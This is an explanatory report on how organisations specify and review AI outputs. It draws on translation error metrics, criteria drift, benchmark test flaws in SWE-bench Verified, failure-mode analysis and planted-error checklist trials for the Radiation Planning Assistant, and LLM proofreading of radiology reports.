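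A graded rubric captures the difference. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had people rate machine translations from 0 to 6. A 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, a 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning, and a 2 meant it kept some but missed significant parts. But two reviewers can give a 4 for different reasons, and the score doesn't show what either of them found. On this scale, the chatbot's answer might well earn a 4 for conveying most of what the resident needed, even though she could lose the grant because of the missing part.

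Another option is to have reviewers mark each error, name its type and judge its severity, and then to calculate the score from a table of weights. Translation researchers developed a framework for this called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag and colleagues, who work at Google, adapted it for general machine translation. Their reviewers marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence or so, and sorted them into categories such as accuracy, fluency and terminology. The weights were as follows:

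| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors | 25 |
| Any other major error, which may confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor error, which readers would notice but which does not change the meaning | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a personal preference | 0 |

Suppose three translators review the same sentence, counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The first marks a mistranslated verb as major, a clumsy phrase as minor and a misplaced comma as minor punctuation, which gives 6.1. The second marks only the verb, also as major, which gives 5. The third marks the verb and the clumsy phrase, both as minor, which gives 2. The sentence's score is the average, about 4.4, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). If the third translator had also marked the verb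 as major, the score would have been 5.7. The definition of "major" can therefore affect the score more than whether a reviewer spots the comma.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. The weights therefore don't measure how much harm an error does. The researchers also dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM include, because whether an error is critical depends on how people will use the translation. A council knows how people will use its chatbot's answers, so it can keep that level.

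It also needs a different way to reach a verdict. With these weights, an answer with one missing deadline scores the same as an answer with five clumsy phrases. This may be tolerable when the council is comparing two chatbots over thousands of answers, but when it is deciding whether a particular answer can be sent, one critical failure should block that answer, whatever its total score.

### What translation researchers learned from counting errors

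Freitag and colleagues applied their scheme to translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition. They took ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Machines produced most of the sets, but human translators produced two or three in each language pair. Three professional translators marked the errors in each segment.

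The results differed sharply from the competition's own ratings, which were scores from 0 to 100 given by crowdworkers for Chinese and by a mix of researchers and translators for German. The competition ranked one of the human translations into German last of ten, but the error count ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. For Chinese, the competition's ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking by error count. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the competition's ratings had made machines look closer to human translators than they were.

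Most of this difference seems to come from who did the rating rather than from the error list. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals rate everything on the 0–6 scale, with no error list. They also placed all the human translations first and ranked the machines in nearly the same order as the error count did, so the simple scale worked well enough for ranking systems when professionals used it. Crowdworkers using the same scale gave their highest score for Chinese to a machine and ranked one of the two human translations seventh.

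Freitag and colleagues argue that the error count is still better at separating systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese systems that differ by only 0.04 points on the simple scale but by 0.29 on the error count in their tables (0.19 in the text). But error scores are more spread out in general. The gap between the two systems is 29% of the range between the best and worst machine on the simple scale and 35% on the error count, so the advantage is small. The comparison also lacks an independent standard, because the researchers judged the other methods against the error count.

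The clearer benefit of an error list is that it shows developers what to fix, which a single score such as 4 does not. From the list, the researchers could see that mistranslated words and phrases caused most of the major errors, and that one German system was outstanding in accuracy but average in fluency, while another was the reverse.

In later evaluations, reviewers still mark errors, but the marking is simpler. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), reviewers highlight each error and call it major or minor without naming its type, and then give the translation an overall score. Reviewers agreed with each other more than they did under MQM, worked 32% faster and did not need training in the categories. Scores calculated from the highlighted errors alone worked less well than the reviewers' own overall scores.

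According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), MQM and this simpler method had become the two dominant methods at WMT by October 2026. In the simpler method, the final score decides which system is better, and the highlighting prepares the reviewer to give that score. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a further variant, in which reviewers see several translations of the same text together and score each in steps of 5%, with a description for each band. For instance, a score between 45% and 60% means the text is "usable only after substantial revision".

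A council could copy this arrangement by having its reviewers check each answer against the six requirements and then judge separately whether it would help the resident. If an answer meets every requirement but the reviewer still thinks it wouldn't help, the specification is probably incomplete.

### Criteria drift

Reviewers often discover what they want only when they see outputs that lack it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for AI outputs, and watched nine experienced developers use it. A language model had picked out up to three well-known names, such as those of people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The developers thought aloud for up to 40 minutes as they graded some of its answers and decided which criteria a good answer should meet.

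Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also twice admitted failing an answer just to be consistent with earlier grades.

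The developers could agree on a criterion but interpret it differently. All nine wanted no hashtags in the answers. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character, so it matched what only one of them wanted.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find their criteria. They doubt that more time would have led the developers in their study to settle on fixed criteria, and compare them to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they mark essays. The study was small and did not independently measure whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones.

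Adding a criterion should be treated differently from relaxing one. A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a new type of error has learned something about the task. One who relaxes a criterion because the model keeps failing it may have found that it was too strict, or may just have got used to bad answers and begun fitting the standard to the output.

### Revising a specification safely

An organisation can allow the useful revisions by keeping the outputs that shape the specification apart from the outputs it is meant to judge:

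1. The person responsible for the aim writes a first version from that aim and the official sources, before reading any outputs.
2. Reviewers try it out on a practice batch of, say, 30 outputs that will not count towards the result.
3. Anyone who wants to change a criterion gives a reason based on what users need or on a source. How often the system fails the criterion is not a reason.
4. The person responsible accepts or refuses each change, and records the date, the reason and the old wording.
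5. Reviewers regrade the practice batch with the new version. Once it causes no more surprises, they freeze it and apply it to outputs that nobody has used for revising it.
6. If a new kind of serious failure appears after that, the reviewer reports it separately and the person responsible decides what happens to that output. The new criterion goes into the next version, and reviewers recheck earlier outputs for the same failure.

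Suppose 18 of the 30 practice answers about the insulation grant leave out the closing date. By the 18th, a reviewer may have started to think of the date as optional. It would be acceptable to drop the requirement because the council has abolished the deadline, but not because most answers omit it. A reviewer can test a reason by asking whether it would be convincing if a council clerk had written the answers.

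Another practice answer might give the right date after 400 words of legal explanation, where few residents would see it. The reviewer proposes a rule that the date must appear in the first three sentences. She would not have thought of this rule without seeing the answer, but the aim justifies it, so the manager can accept it.

The procedure as a whole is untested, and it is too much work for a single consulting report, which has no practice batch. For a one-off output, the reviewer can at least write down the requirements before opening the draft and note any that she changes afterwards.

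### Using disagreement to find badly worded items

Drift can also begin with ambiguous wording. In August 2026, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues reported an easy way to find such wording in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. Language models and a human expert answer the same checklist, and reviewers then look at the items where the answers differ.

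Their checklist had 21 yes/no items on how well a study reports its methods. It was written for studies that group people by how they change over time, such as how they recover from a trauma. Five language models applied it to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that human experts had already rated. On some items, the models nearly always matched the experts. On the worst item, they matched only about 10% of the time, far less often than random guessing would, which suggests that they consistently interpreted the item differently.

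One troublesome item was whether the paper gave the size of each group for every statistical model tested. The language models tended to answer "yes" if they found the sizes for some of the statistical models, while the human raters required all of them. The researchers split the item in two, one for the final statistical model and one for the complete set. Another item concerned "information about the distribution" of the variables. The language models counted basic descriptive statistics as enough, but the human raters wanted evidence that the authors had tested their assumptions, so the researchers added examples of such tests.

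After the revision, agreement among the five models and the human rater on the same papers rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance. Agreement was about as high on papers from two other fields. Each model also agreed more closely with the human ratings than before.

Part of the improvement may come from making the checklist easier rather than clearer. The researchers removed four of the 21 items, including the one with 10% agreement, on whether the paper had a plot for each model. The human raters had required a plot for every model, while the language models had accepted a single plot. An organisation that needed those plots would have been wrong to drop the item because the language models misread it. Nobody rated the 38 original papers again, so the researchers converted the old human answers to fit the new items.

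Ten of the 15 possible pairs among the six raters are pairs of language models, so the kappa mainly reflects how much the models agreed with each other. Van der Kuil and colleagues did not test whether two human reviewers would agree with each other more often when using the new wording. The method is best used to list suspect items, and a person then has to decide whether the wording or the language model is at fault in each case.

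### Two specifications for AI-assisted research

Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose a standard for AI-assisted systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question. The standard's core is a validation matrix, a table that lists, for each step of the work, what the team must validate and the minimum evidence it must keep.

If an AI system suggests search terms, for instance, the team must show that the search finds studies already known to be relevant. If it copies numbers out of papers, a person must check every value used in the analysis, but a random sample may be enough for descriptive details such as a study's country. If it drafts text, a person must verify each sentence that affects the conclusions. The amount of checking grows with the damage an error could do, much as in the severity column for the insulation grant.

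Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour also want the criteria for including a study to be decision rules, "not aspirational prose", with explicit instructions for borderline cases. They recommend using AI as a critic to invent awkward cases that expose ambiguities in the criteria. Any later change to the criteria, prompts or AI model requires a dated record and a new test on the set of known studies.

The matrix specifies what kind of evidence a team needs, but rarely how much. A team still has to decide how many relevant studies its AI may miss, and Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour acknowledge that no universal threshold exists. They revised the framework after consulting 21 researchers and information specialists, but say this did not test whether it works.

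*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a different problem. When an AI system checks a research claim with mathematical or statistical software, it must first translate the claim into something the software can run. If the translation is wrong, the software gives a correct verdict on the wrong claim. People can make the same mistake without software, for example by checking that a cited article exists when they needed to check that it supports the sentence citing it.

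Eigner and colleagues therefore freeze the list of claims before any software runs. The AI then turns each translated version back into plain words, and an auditor compares these with the original claim. A mismatch is critical if the statement has changed, major if a quantity differs or part of the claim remains unchecked, and minor if only the form differs. Each claim ends up with one of five verdicts:

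- the check was faithful to the claim;
- the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's;
- the software checked a different statement;
- nobody can decide whether the check was faithful;
- a faithful attempt failed to prove the claim.

If several apply, the claim gets the worst one. A changed statement counts as worse than a failed proof because readers would mistake it for an answer to the original question.

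When a claim has two readings and one might be true while the other is false, the system has to test both. In the published example, a claim gives the maximum of a function as 0.37, but the true maximum is about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded, and only the author can say which was intended. For smaller ambiguities, the system follows default rules that the researchers wrote in advance, so it cannot choose whichever reading is easiest to confirm. A person may change a claim later only by approving it as a new version.

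These are sensible rules, and the one about testing both readings would suit the council's two closing dates. But Eigner and colleagues ran only the software stage of their framework, on two short claims, and did not carry out the audit meant to catch bad translations. They say they have not measured how often the framework finds a deviation, how much human time it takes or saves, or what a careful reader would find without it. They also point out that a single AI writes the translations for all the software, so it could misread a claim the same way each time.

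### SWE-bench Verified

A specification can pass a careful review and still be wrong. Programmers often write specifications as tests that a computer can run. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, an AI system receives a description of a problem in a real program and changes the code to solve it. The change counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unfairness, according to its announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three developers followed a rubric to rate each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the description was clear enough and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any problem that scored 2 or more, so one reviewer could rule a problem out. The 500 problems in the final set, SWE-bench Verified, all passed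 this review.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the description did not give. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the programmer would have had to guess. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

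The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked problems that AI models often failed, and one reason for failing is a test that rejects correct solutions. If none of the other 362 problems had this flaw, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. If the audit is right, the rate is at least that high, which is still a lot for a set that developers had screened for this flaw.

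In 2024 the developers may have missed these flaws because they had to imagine the solutions that a test would wrongly reject. By 2026 AI models had produced many real attempts, and an auditor could check whether the failed ones were actually wrong. Criteria drift is legitimate when, as here, outputs reveal a fault in the standard that was hard to foresee.

A council can do the same with its chatbot. It can collect the answers that failed and ask someone who knows the scheme, but has not seen the specification, whether a resident could have relied on them. An answer that failed for not giving the date 31 March may have said "by the end of this month", which means the same thing in March.

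## Building a checklist from known failures and testing it with planted errors

A full specification usually contains more points than a reviewer can check on every output, so a checklist includes only some of them. Whoever writes it needs to know how the AI system tends to fail and which failures reviewers overlook. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), an AI tool for radiotherapy, have published each stage of that work, including the tests that went badly.

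A team at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is building the RPA for clinics with few specialists. Clinic staff upload a CT scan and enter the prescription, which states what to treat and with what dose. The RPA then draws contours (outlines) of the target and nearby organs and calculates a plan for the radiation beams. A doctor and a medical physicist review the plan before treatment starts.

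### Scoring the ways a plan can go wrong

The developers used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from military and industrial engineering. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways in which each step can fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. Confusingly, a high detectability score means that the failure is likely to go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

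In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the RPA's plans for cervical cancer. They divided the work into 30 steps and found 68 ways in which those steps could fail, with 113 causes. Six physicists at centres in South Africa and Botswana that might use the tool checked that the list fitted their own practice. The team could base the occurrence score for software faults on trial runs with about 500 scans, but had to estimate it for human mistakes. A software fault that appeared twice in the trial runs scored 6, which stands for fewer than one case in 200.

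Doctors, therapists and software developers joined physicists in a broader analysis that followed. In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) describe 290 failure modes, of which 126 do not arise in manual planning. Scoring them took twenty 90-minute meetings. The team decided to act on any failure mode that scored above 125, and 21 exceeded that score. Automation bias was among the causes of the ten highest-scoring failure modes. The *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025) of another fully automated workflow similarly rated the points where people interact with the software as riskier than its technical parts.

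Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) published scores for seven of the RPA's failure modes in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. One is a wrong prescription on the form that specifies what the RPA should plan. The team scored its severity at 9, on a scale where 10 means that the patient could die, and its occurrence at 6. They scored its detectability at 3 because they expected reviewers to notice it most of the time. The risk priority number is 9 × 6 × 3 = 162, which is above the threshold.

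Kisling and colleagues had also scored a wrongly changed prescription at 162, but with an occurrence of 3 and a detectability of 6. Their scores describe a rare mistake that reviewers often miss, while the 2023 scores describe a more frequent one that reviewers usually catch. A checklist item might help with the rare mistake, but a better form would do more to reduce the frequent one. The team can't tell from the product alone which problem it has.

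Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, consider the multiplication invalid. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. A trivial failure with a severity of 2 would also score 162 (2 × 9 × 9) if it happened almost constantly and almost nobody could see it.

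The 2023 table also contains slips. A misplaced reference point, which sets the edge of the treated area, has scores of 6, 4 and 5, which multiply to 120, but the table gives 150. The threshold for action is 125, so the failure requires action at 150 but not at 120. A team writing a checklist would do better to keep the three scores separate and look first for severe failures that reviewers are likely to miss.

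Experts find it hard to say which failures those are. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario score 63 failure modes. The physicists disagreed most about detectability, even after discussing it. The researchers also tried a newer method from the car industry, which replaces the multiplication of scores with a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. The newer method rated seven failure modes as high risk, and the older method rated the same seven and 23 others as high risk. The newer method's list is shorter partly because it gives less weight to detectability, which a checklist is supposed to improve.

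A team may also overlook a kind of failure entirely. Two English hospital teams listed ways that the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, and Shebl and colleagues compared their work with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters should therefore build its checklist first from its incident reports and the corrections its doctors have already made, then ask a committee what else might go wrong.

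The list also needs revising once the system is in use. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital in Würzburg analysed the risks of an AI-driven system that adapts radiotherapy plans to the patient's anatomy on the day. The hospital then recorded 126 irregularities in the first year. The team had foreseen many of them, but not, for example, that a few stray clicks could freeze an outline the software was supposed to recalculate. When the team repeated the analysis, two of the highest-ranked risks came from steps the hospital had added to its workflow since the first one.

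The revision took the Würzburg team about 100 hours, plus roughly another 100 hours of preparation. Many organisations can't spare that much time. In a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Seven of the others failed for lack of time. In *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) warn against saving time by copying another clinic's analysis, because clinics with the same equipment can work very differently. The report, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), brought the method into wide use in radiotherapy.

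### Planting errors to measure detection

Planting errors lets researchers measure how often reviewers catch them, rather than rely on the experts' guesses about detectability. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review the charts as usual. The physicists caught the errors in 67% of 113 opportunities. They noticed 92% of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescribed one, but nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan. Few physicists reviewed the CT scan error, so its true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

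Reviewers who know that a test contains errors may look harder than they normally would. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, avoided this by slipping faulty plans into the meetings at which doctors review one another's patients. Anyone who copies this design outside a simulation needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors afterwards, so that none reaches a patient.

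Planted errors are also useful for training. Physicists may check several plans before finding a serious problem, so few get much practice at recognising one. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* provides mock charts with known errors for them to practise on.

### From 90 items to 18

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) turned the RPA's failure modes into a checklist and added points from the profession's general guidance on plan review. The first version had 90 items. Eight physicists at MD Anderson, all with at least two years' experience, tested it on plans with planted errors. The errors included treatment on the wrong side of the body, an overall dose scaled too high or too low, and a target that did not receive its intended coverage.

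Each physicist reviewed ten plans in the usual way and, two weeks later, ten different plans with the checklist. Five plans in each set had an error. Together, the physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

The physicists all worked without the list first, so by the second round they had already practised on ten of the RPA's plans. Nealon and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the gain. If half the physicists had started with the list, the researchers could have separated the effect of the list from the effect of practice.

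In the survey afterwards, 80% of the physicists considered the checklist too long. Since 80% of eight people isn't a whole number, some of them presumably didn't answer. They complained that the list repeated much of what they checked anyway. The researchers cut it to 18 items by removing most of the points that belong to any plan review, but kept every item about how an automatically generated plan can fail.

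The second experiment had a better design. Fourteen medical physics residents, who are physicists in clinical training, were randomly assigned to review ten plans each with or without the 18-item list. The eight without it found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it found 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The groups were unequal because residents had dropped out of the checklist group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. If, for example, two residents left who would each have found only one of their five errors, the checklist group would have found 23 of 40 errors with them included, against 21 of 40 for the other group, and most of the benefit would have disappeared.

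Nealon and colleagues report that residents without the list found an average of 2.9 errors each, but 21 errors among eight people is an average of 2.6. The lower figure is probably right, because a standard t-test using the reported spread of scores gives a p-value of about 0.08 for a mean of 2.6, which matches the published one, and about 0.2 for a mean of 2.9.

Both experiments were too small to reliably detect effects of this size. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 53% to 70%, researchers would need about 120 opportunities to find an error in each group, and more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. The two groups of residents had 40 and 30 opportunities. Still, both experiments found a gain of nearly 20 percentage points with different reviewers and different weaknesses, so together they are better evidence than either is alone.

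There is no sign that shortening the list did any harm, but the results do not show that 18 items work as well as 90, because the residents were less experienced than the physicists and, by their own account, spent less time on each plan. Reviewers in both experiments mostly reported taking less than half an hour per plan, and those surveyed said the list had not made the review longer, though nobody appears to have timed them.

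This result is more favourable than that of Braz and colleagues, whose checklists had no measurable benefit beyond that of a short instruction. The RPA's reviewers had also received something like that instruction, in training videos that explained which errors could occur and how to detect them. However, only 60% of respondents in the first experiment, and 29% of the residents, had gone through all the training material. For the rest, the checklist may have been the first clear account of what could go wrong.

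### Which errors the list helped with

The benefit depended on the error and on who was looking for it:

| Planted error | Reviewers | Found without the list | Found with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose scaled too high or too low | Physicists | 25% | 75% |
| Target coverage not as prescribed | Physicists | 50% | 100% |
| Target coverage not as prescribed | Residents | 0% | 17% |

Each percentage comes from only six or eight people, so 17% is one resident out of six. But the pattern fits what the earlier experiments suggested. An experienced physicist can tell whether a dose is scaled correctly once prompted to look. The residents had a checklist item reminding them to check the target, but they could not yet reliably tell whether it was right, probably because some targets follow groups of lymph nodes whose limits are hard to see on a scan.

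Reviewers rarely missed a misplaced reference point or isocentre (the point where the beams meet), with or without the checklist. Both errors are somewhat specific to the RPA, and Nealon and colleagues think reviewers caught them because the plan report displays them clearly. When nearly everyone already catches an error, a checklist item for it mainly adds time to the review.

An organisation's own tests could fill two gaps in the experiments. The published results omit how often reviewers wrongly faulted the sound plans, which made up half of the total. The planted errors also came from the same failure analysis as the checklist, so nobody knows whether the list made reviewers worse at noticing other errors. A test should include a few errors that the list does not mention, particularly since the medical students in Kämmer's study became more confident with a printed list even when it lacked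 the right diagnosis.

### Approving a plan without checking it

The 2023 hazard tests covered three points at which a person must approve something before the RPA continues. Participants were told only that they would be assessing how easy the RPA was to use. They did not know that the material might contain errors, which made their task more like ordinary work.

Four trainee radiation oncologists compared ten order forms with the patients' prescriptions. All four noticed a wrong dose, but two missed a form that selected the wrong lymph nodes, for an overall detection rate of 75%. The experts had rated the lymph-node error the easiest to notice of the seven failures in the table, with a detectability score of 2. Its risk priority number, 40, was the lowest of the seven.

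The trainees explained that the form packed the choices for three target areas into one dense list. The developers separated the choices by side of the body, and five new trainees then found every error. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. If the new layout had made no difference, both people who missed the error would still have been in the first group about one time in six. But all five new trainees preferred the new form, and it added nothing for reviewers to fill in.

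Five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans using what was in effect a short checklist of six yes/no questions, such as whether the scan showed enough of the body. A single "no" stopped the scan from going forward. Four therapists caught all three planted errors. The fifth described every problem aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved every scan. The published table lists this therapist as having caught one of the three errors, which makes the group's average 87%, although the abstract gives 83%.

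Another checklist item would not have helped this therapist, who had already seen the problems. The failure came between noticing them and recording the answer. The software could require a short comment with each rejection, but Beck and colleagues found that people flag fewer errors when flagging means extra typing. Requiring a comment with every answer, including approvals, would make approving and rejecting take similar effort, though nobody has tested this here.

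The last test had the worst result. Four physicists uploaded finished contours, matched their names to the RPA's own, and approved a document that showed every slice of the scan. None of them noticed that one patient's target outline was missing from ten slices. A software bug had hidden the warning about edited contours from the first physicist, but the other three missed the gap after the developers had fixed the bug.

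The physicists had treated the step as an upload, not a safety check. Several said that judging contours was the doctor's job and that they were reluctant to question it. They also found the document overwhelmingly long. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group of the RPA's 290 failure modes concerned the editing, review and upload of contours, the part of the workflow that included the approval step that caught nothing. Nealon and colleagues decided that the RPA's safety could not depend on that step, and that a doctor must check the contours before approving the final plan.

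Reviewers rated their confidence highly on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.2 for the trainee doctors, 4.8 for the therapists and 4 for the physicists. The therapist who approved every scan gave a 5. The two trainees who had missed an error gave a 4 and a 5, while the two who had found everything each gave a 4. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will therefore learn little about how many errors they missed.

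### Wrong margins

In September 2026, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, by Court, Douglas and colleagues, tested ordinary review on a newer prototype of the RPA. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate cancer plans using their usual routine, without a prescribed checklist. Five of the plans contained a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both.

The margin is a band of a few millimetres around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The clinic's rule for the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm in every other direction, but someone had deliberately entered 3 mm all round in four of the plans. Such a plan looks fine because the RPA meets its dose goals for the area it was given. When the researchers measured the dose on the correct area, the typical dose that reached at least 98% of it fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of radiation dose),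 below the required 57.

Court and colleagues report that the physicists detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but the counts in the text and the table do not match that figure or each other. The physicists never flagged a correct prescription. Margins were much harder to check. Two physicists did not comment on margins and missed every error. The other three caught all four wrong margins but also flagged many correct ones. Their specificity was 13%, 31% and 63%, so of the 16 plans with correct margins, the least accurate physicist wrongly flagged 14 and the most accurate flagged six.

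These three were checking conscientiously. Two used the software's measuring tool, which is awkward to use on an irregular three-dimensional shape. The third had the software redraw the margin from the target. But the RPA and the physicists' software draw the same margin slightly differently, so this method could make a correct plan look wrong.

To help the reviewers, Court and colleagues put the words "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" into the outline names for half the plans. Two of the three physicists raised fewer false alarms on those plans, but they may just have been getting used to the task, and reviewers seemed to pay little attention to the names. In a final round, the researchers added a reference outline 5 mm beyond the target, but this did not improve specificity. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them, but only after hearing that margins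 were the issue.

A checklist item such as "Is the margin correct?" would probably have prompted the other two physicists to check the margin too, but it would not have given them a better way to measure it. On this evidence, they might have gone from missing every error to raising false alarms on a third or more of the correct plans. Court and colleagues suggest checklists as one remedy but did not test one.

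### The cost of misses and false alarms

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain an error and 950 are correct. The detection rates below come from the physicists who tried the 90-item list, and the specificities are the best and worst among the three who checked margins:

| Performance | Result per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Detection rate of 68% | 16 errors missed |
| Detection rate of 88% | 6 errors missed |
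| Specificity of 63% | About 352 false alarms |
| Specificity of 13% | About 827 false alarms |

With the higher detection rate, reviewers catch ten more errors, though other checks would catch some of those anyway. *Quality control quantification* found that a physicist's plan review alone would have detected 63% of past incidents, while seven kinds of check together would have detected 97%. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, the higher specificity saves about 79 hours.

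False alarms also make each flag less likely to point to a real error. With a detection rate of 88% and a specificity of 63%, reviewers raise 396 flags, of which one in nine is correct. With the same detection rate and a specificity of 13%, they raise 871, of which one in 20 is correct. The people who handle the flags may well stop taking them seriously.

Because most outputs are correct, small changes in specificity have a large effect on the number of false alarms. Losing one percentage point of specificity adds between nine and ten false alarms, while gaining one point of detection finds half an error. A checklist that raised detection from 68% to 88% but lowered specificity by five points would find ten more errors but raise about 48 more false alarms. That is probably worthwhile in radiotherapy, but it would be a waste of time for spelling mistakes in an internal memo. Nealon and colleagues'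 results do not show how their checklist affected specificity, so nobody can do this calculation for the RPA.

### When a checklist item is the wrong remedy

The reason why reviewers miss an error is a better guide to the remedy than its risk priority number. The tests of the RPA suggest the following:

| Error | Why reviewers missed it | More suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose scaled wrongly | They could judge it but did not look | Checklist item |
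| Target coverage, reviewed by trainees | They lacked the experience to judge it | A more experienced reviewer |
| Wrong lymph nodes selected | The form was too dense | A clearer form |
| Slices missing from a contour | They did not see checking as their task, and the document was long | Software that looks for gaps |
| Wrong margin | They did not look, or could not measure it accurately | Fewer manual entries, and software that measures the margin |

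Software suits the last two errors because both have an exact answer. A program can check every slice of a contour equally thoroughly. For margins, it needs a tolerance because planning systems draw them differently. Court and colleagues consider agreement to within a millimetre a reasonable expectation, which would still distinguish a 3 mm margin from a 6 mm one.

The RPA's developers had included automatic checks early on. In the version that Kisling and colleagues assessed, the software located the isocentre by two independent methods and flagged any difference for human review. It also compared settings with their expected values. Using its own scores, the team predicted that these checks and some guided manual ones would lower the average risk priority number from 91 to 68. The prediction relied on assumptions such as that a "very effective" check would leave 20% of the previously undetected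 failures undetected, and the study did not measure whether any check achieved that.

Court and colleagues' participants ranked default margins first among the remedies. Each clinic would store its usual margins in the RPA, so staff would rarely have to type any, and the software would warn anyone who changed them. The developers are already adding both features, but neither has been tested in the way the physicists were. Checklists ranked third, followed by automatic verification, better training and warnings in the user guide, which many users won't read.

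Defaults also create a risk that someone will forget to change them. Kisling and colleagues gave a wrongly changed prescription a score of 162, but gave 252 to one left at its default value when the doctor had meant to change it. The unchanged value is harder to catch because it looks normal for that kind of patient. The same could happen with margins, and a warning that appears only when someone changes the default would not help. Software that compares the plan with the clinic's usual values would also miss the error, so it would have to check the plan against what the doctor ordered for that patient.

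## Organising the review: people, order of work and AI assistance

Software that compares a plan with the doctor's order can handle an item or two on a checklist, but people still have to answer the rest. Whoever organises the review has to decide who those people are, whether they form their own view before seeing the AI's draft, how many of them read each output, and what to leave to a second AI system. The evidence is strongest on how the AI's draft influences reviewers and on what AI checkers miss, and weakest on measures meant to slow reviewers down.

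### Senior and junior reviewers

Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 radiologists proofread 100 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. Half of the reports were error-free, and the rest contained 64 planted errors, such as "right" for "left", or an abnormality described in the report but missing from its conclusion. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model from early 2025, proofread the same reports twice, once with only a description of the error types and once with six worked examples as well. The researchers split the radiologists into two groups, one for each condition.

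| Share of planted errors found | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 73% | 89% |
| Attending (qualified) radiologists | 67% | 70% |
| Residents (in specialist training) | 38% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |

Each of the radiologists' percentages combines the results of two people, and the two columns cover different people, so the apparent benefit of the examples may only reflect who was in which group. But the gap between seniors and residents is about 35 points in both columns, which is more than the 20 points that the RPA's physicists gained with their 90-item checklist. Proofreading is tedious and easy to give to junior staff, but on these figures, doing so could add more missed errors than a checklist would prevent.

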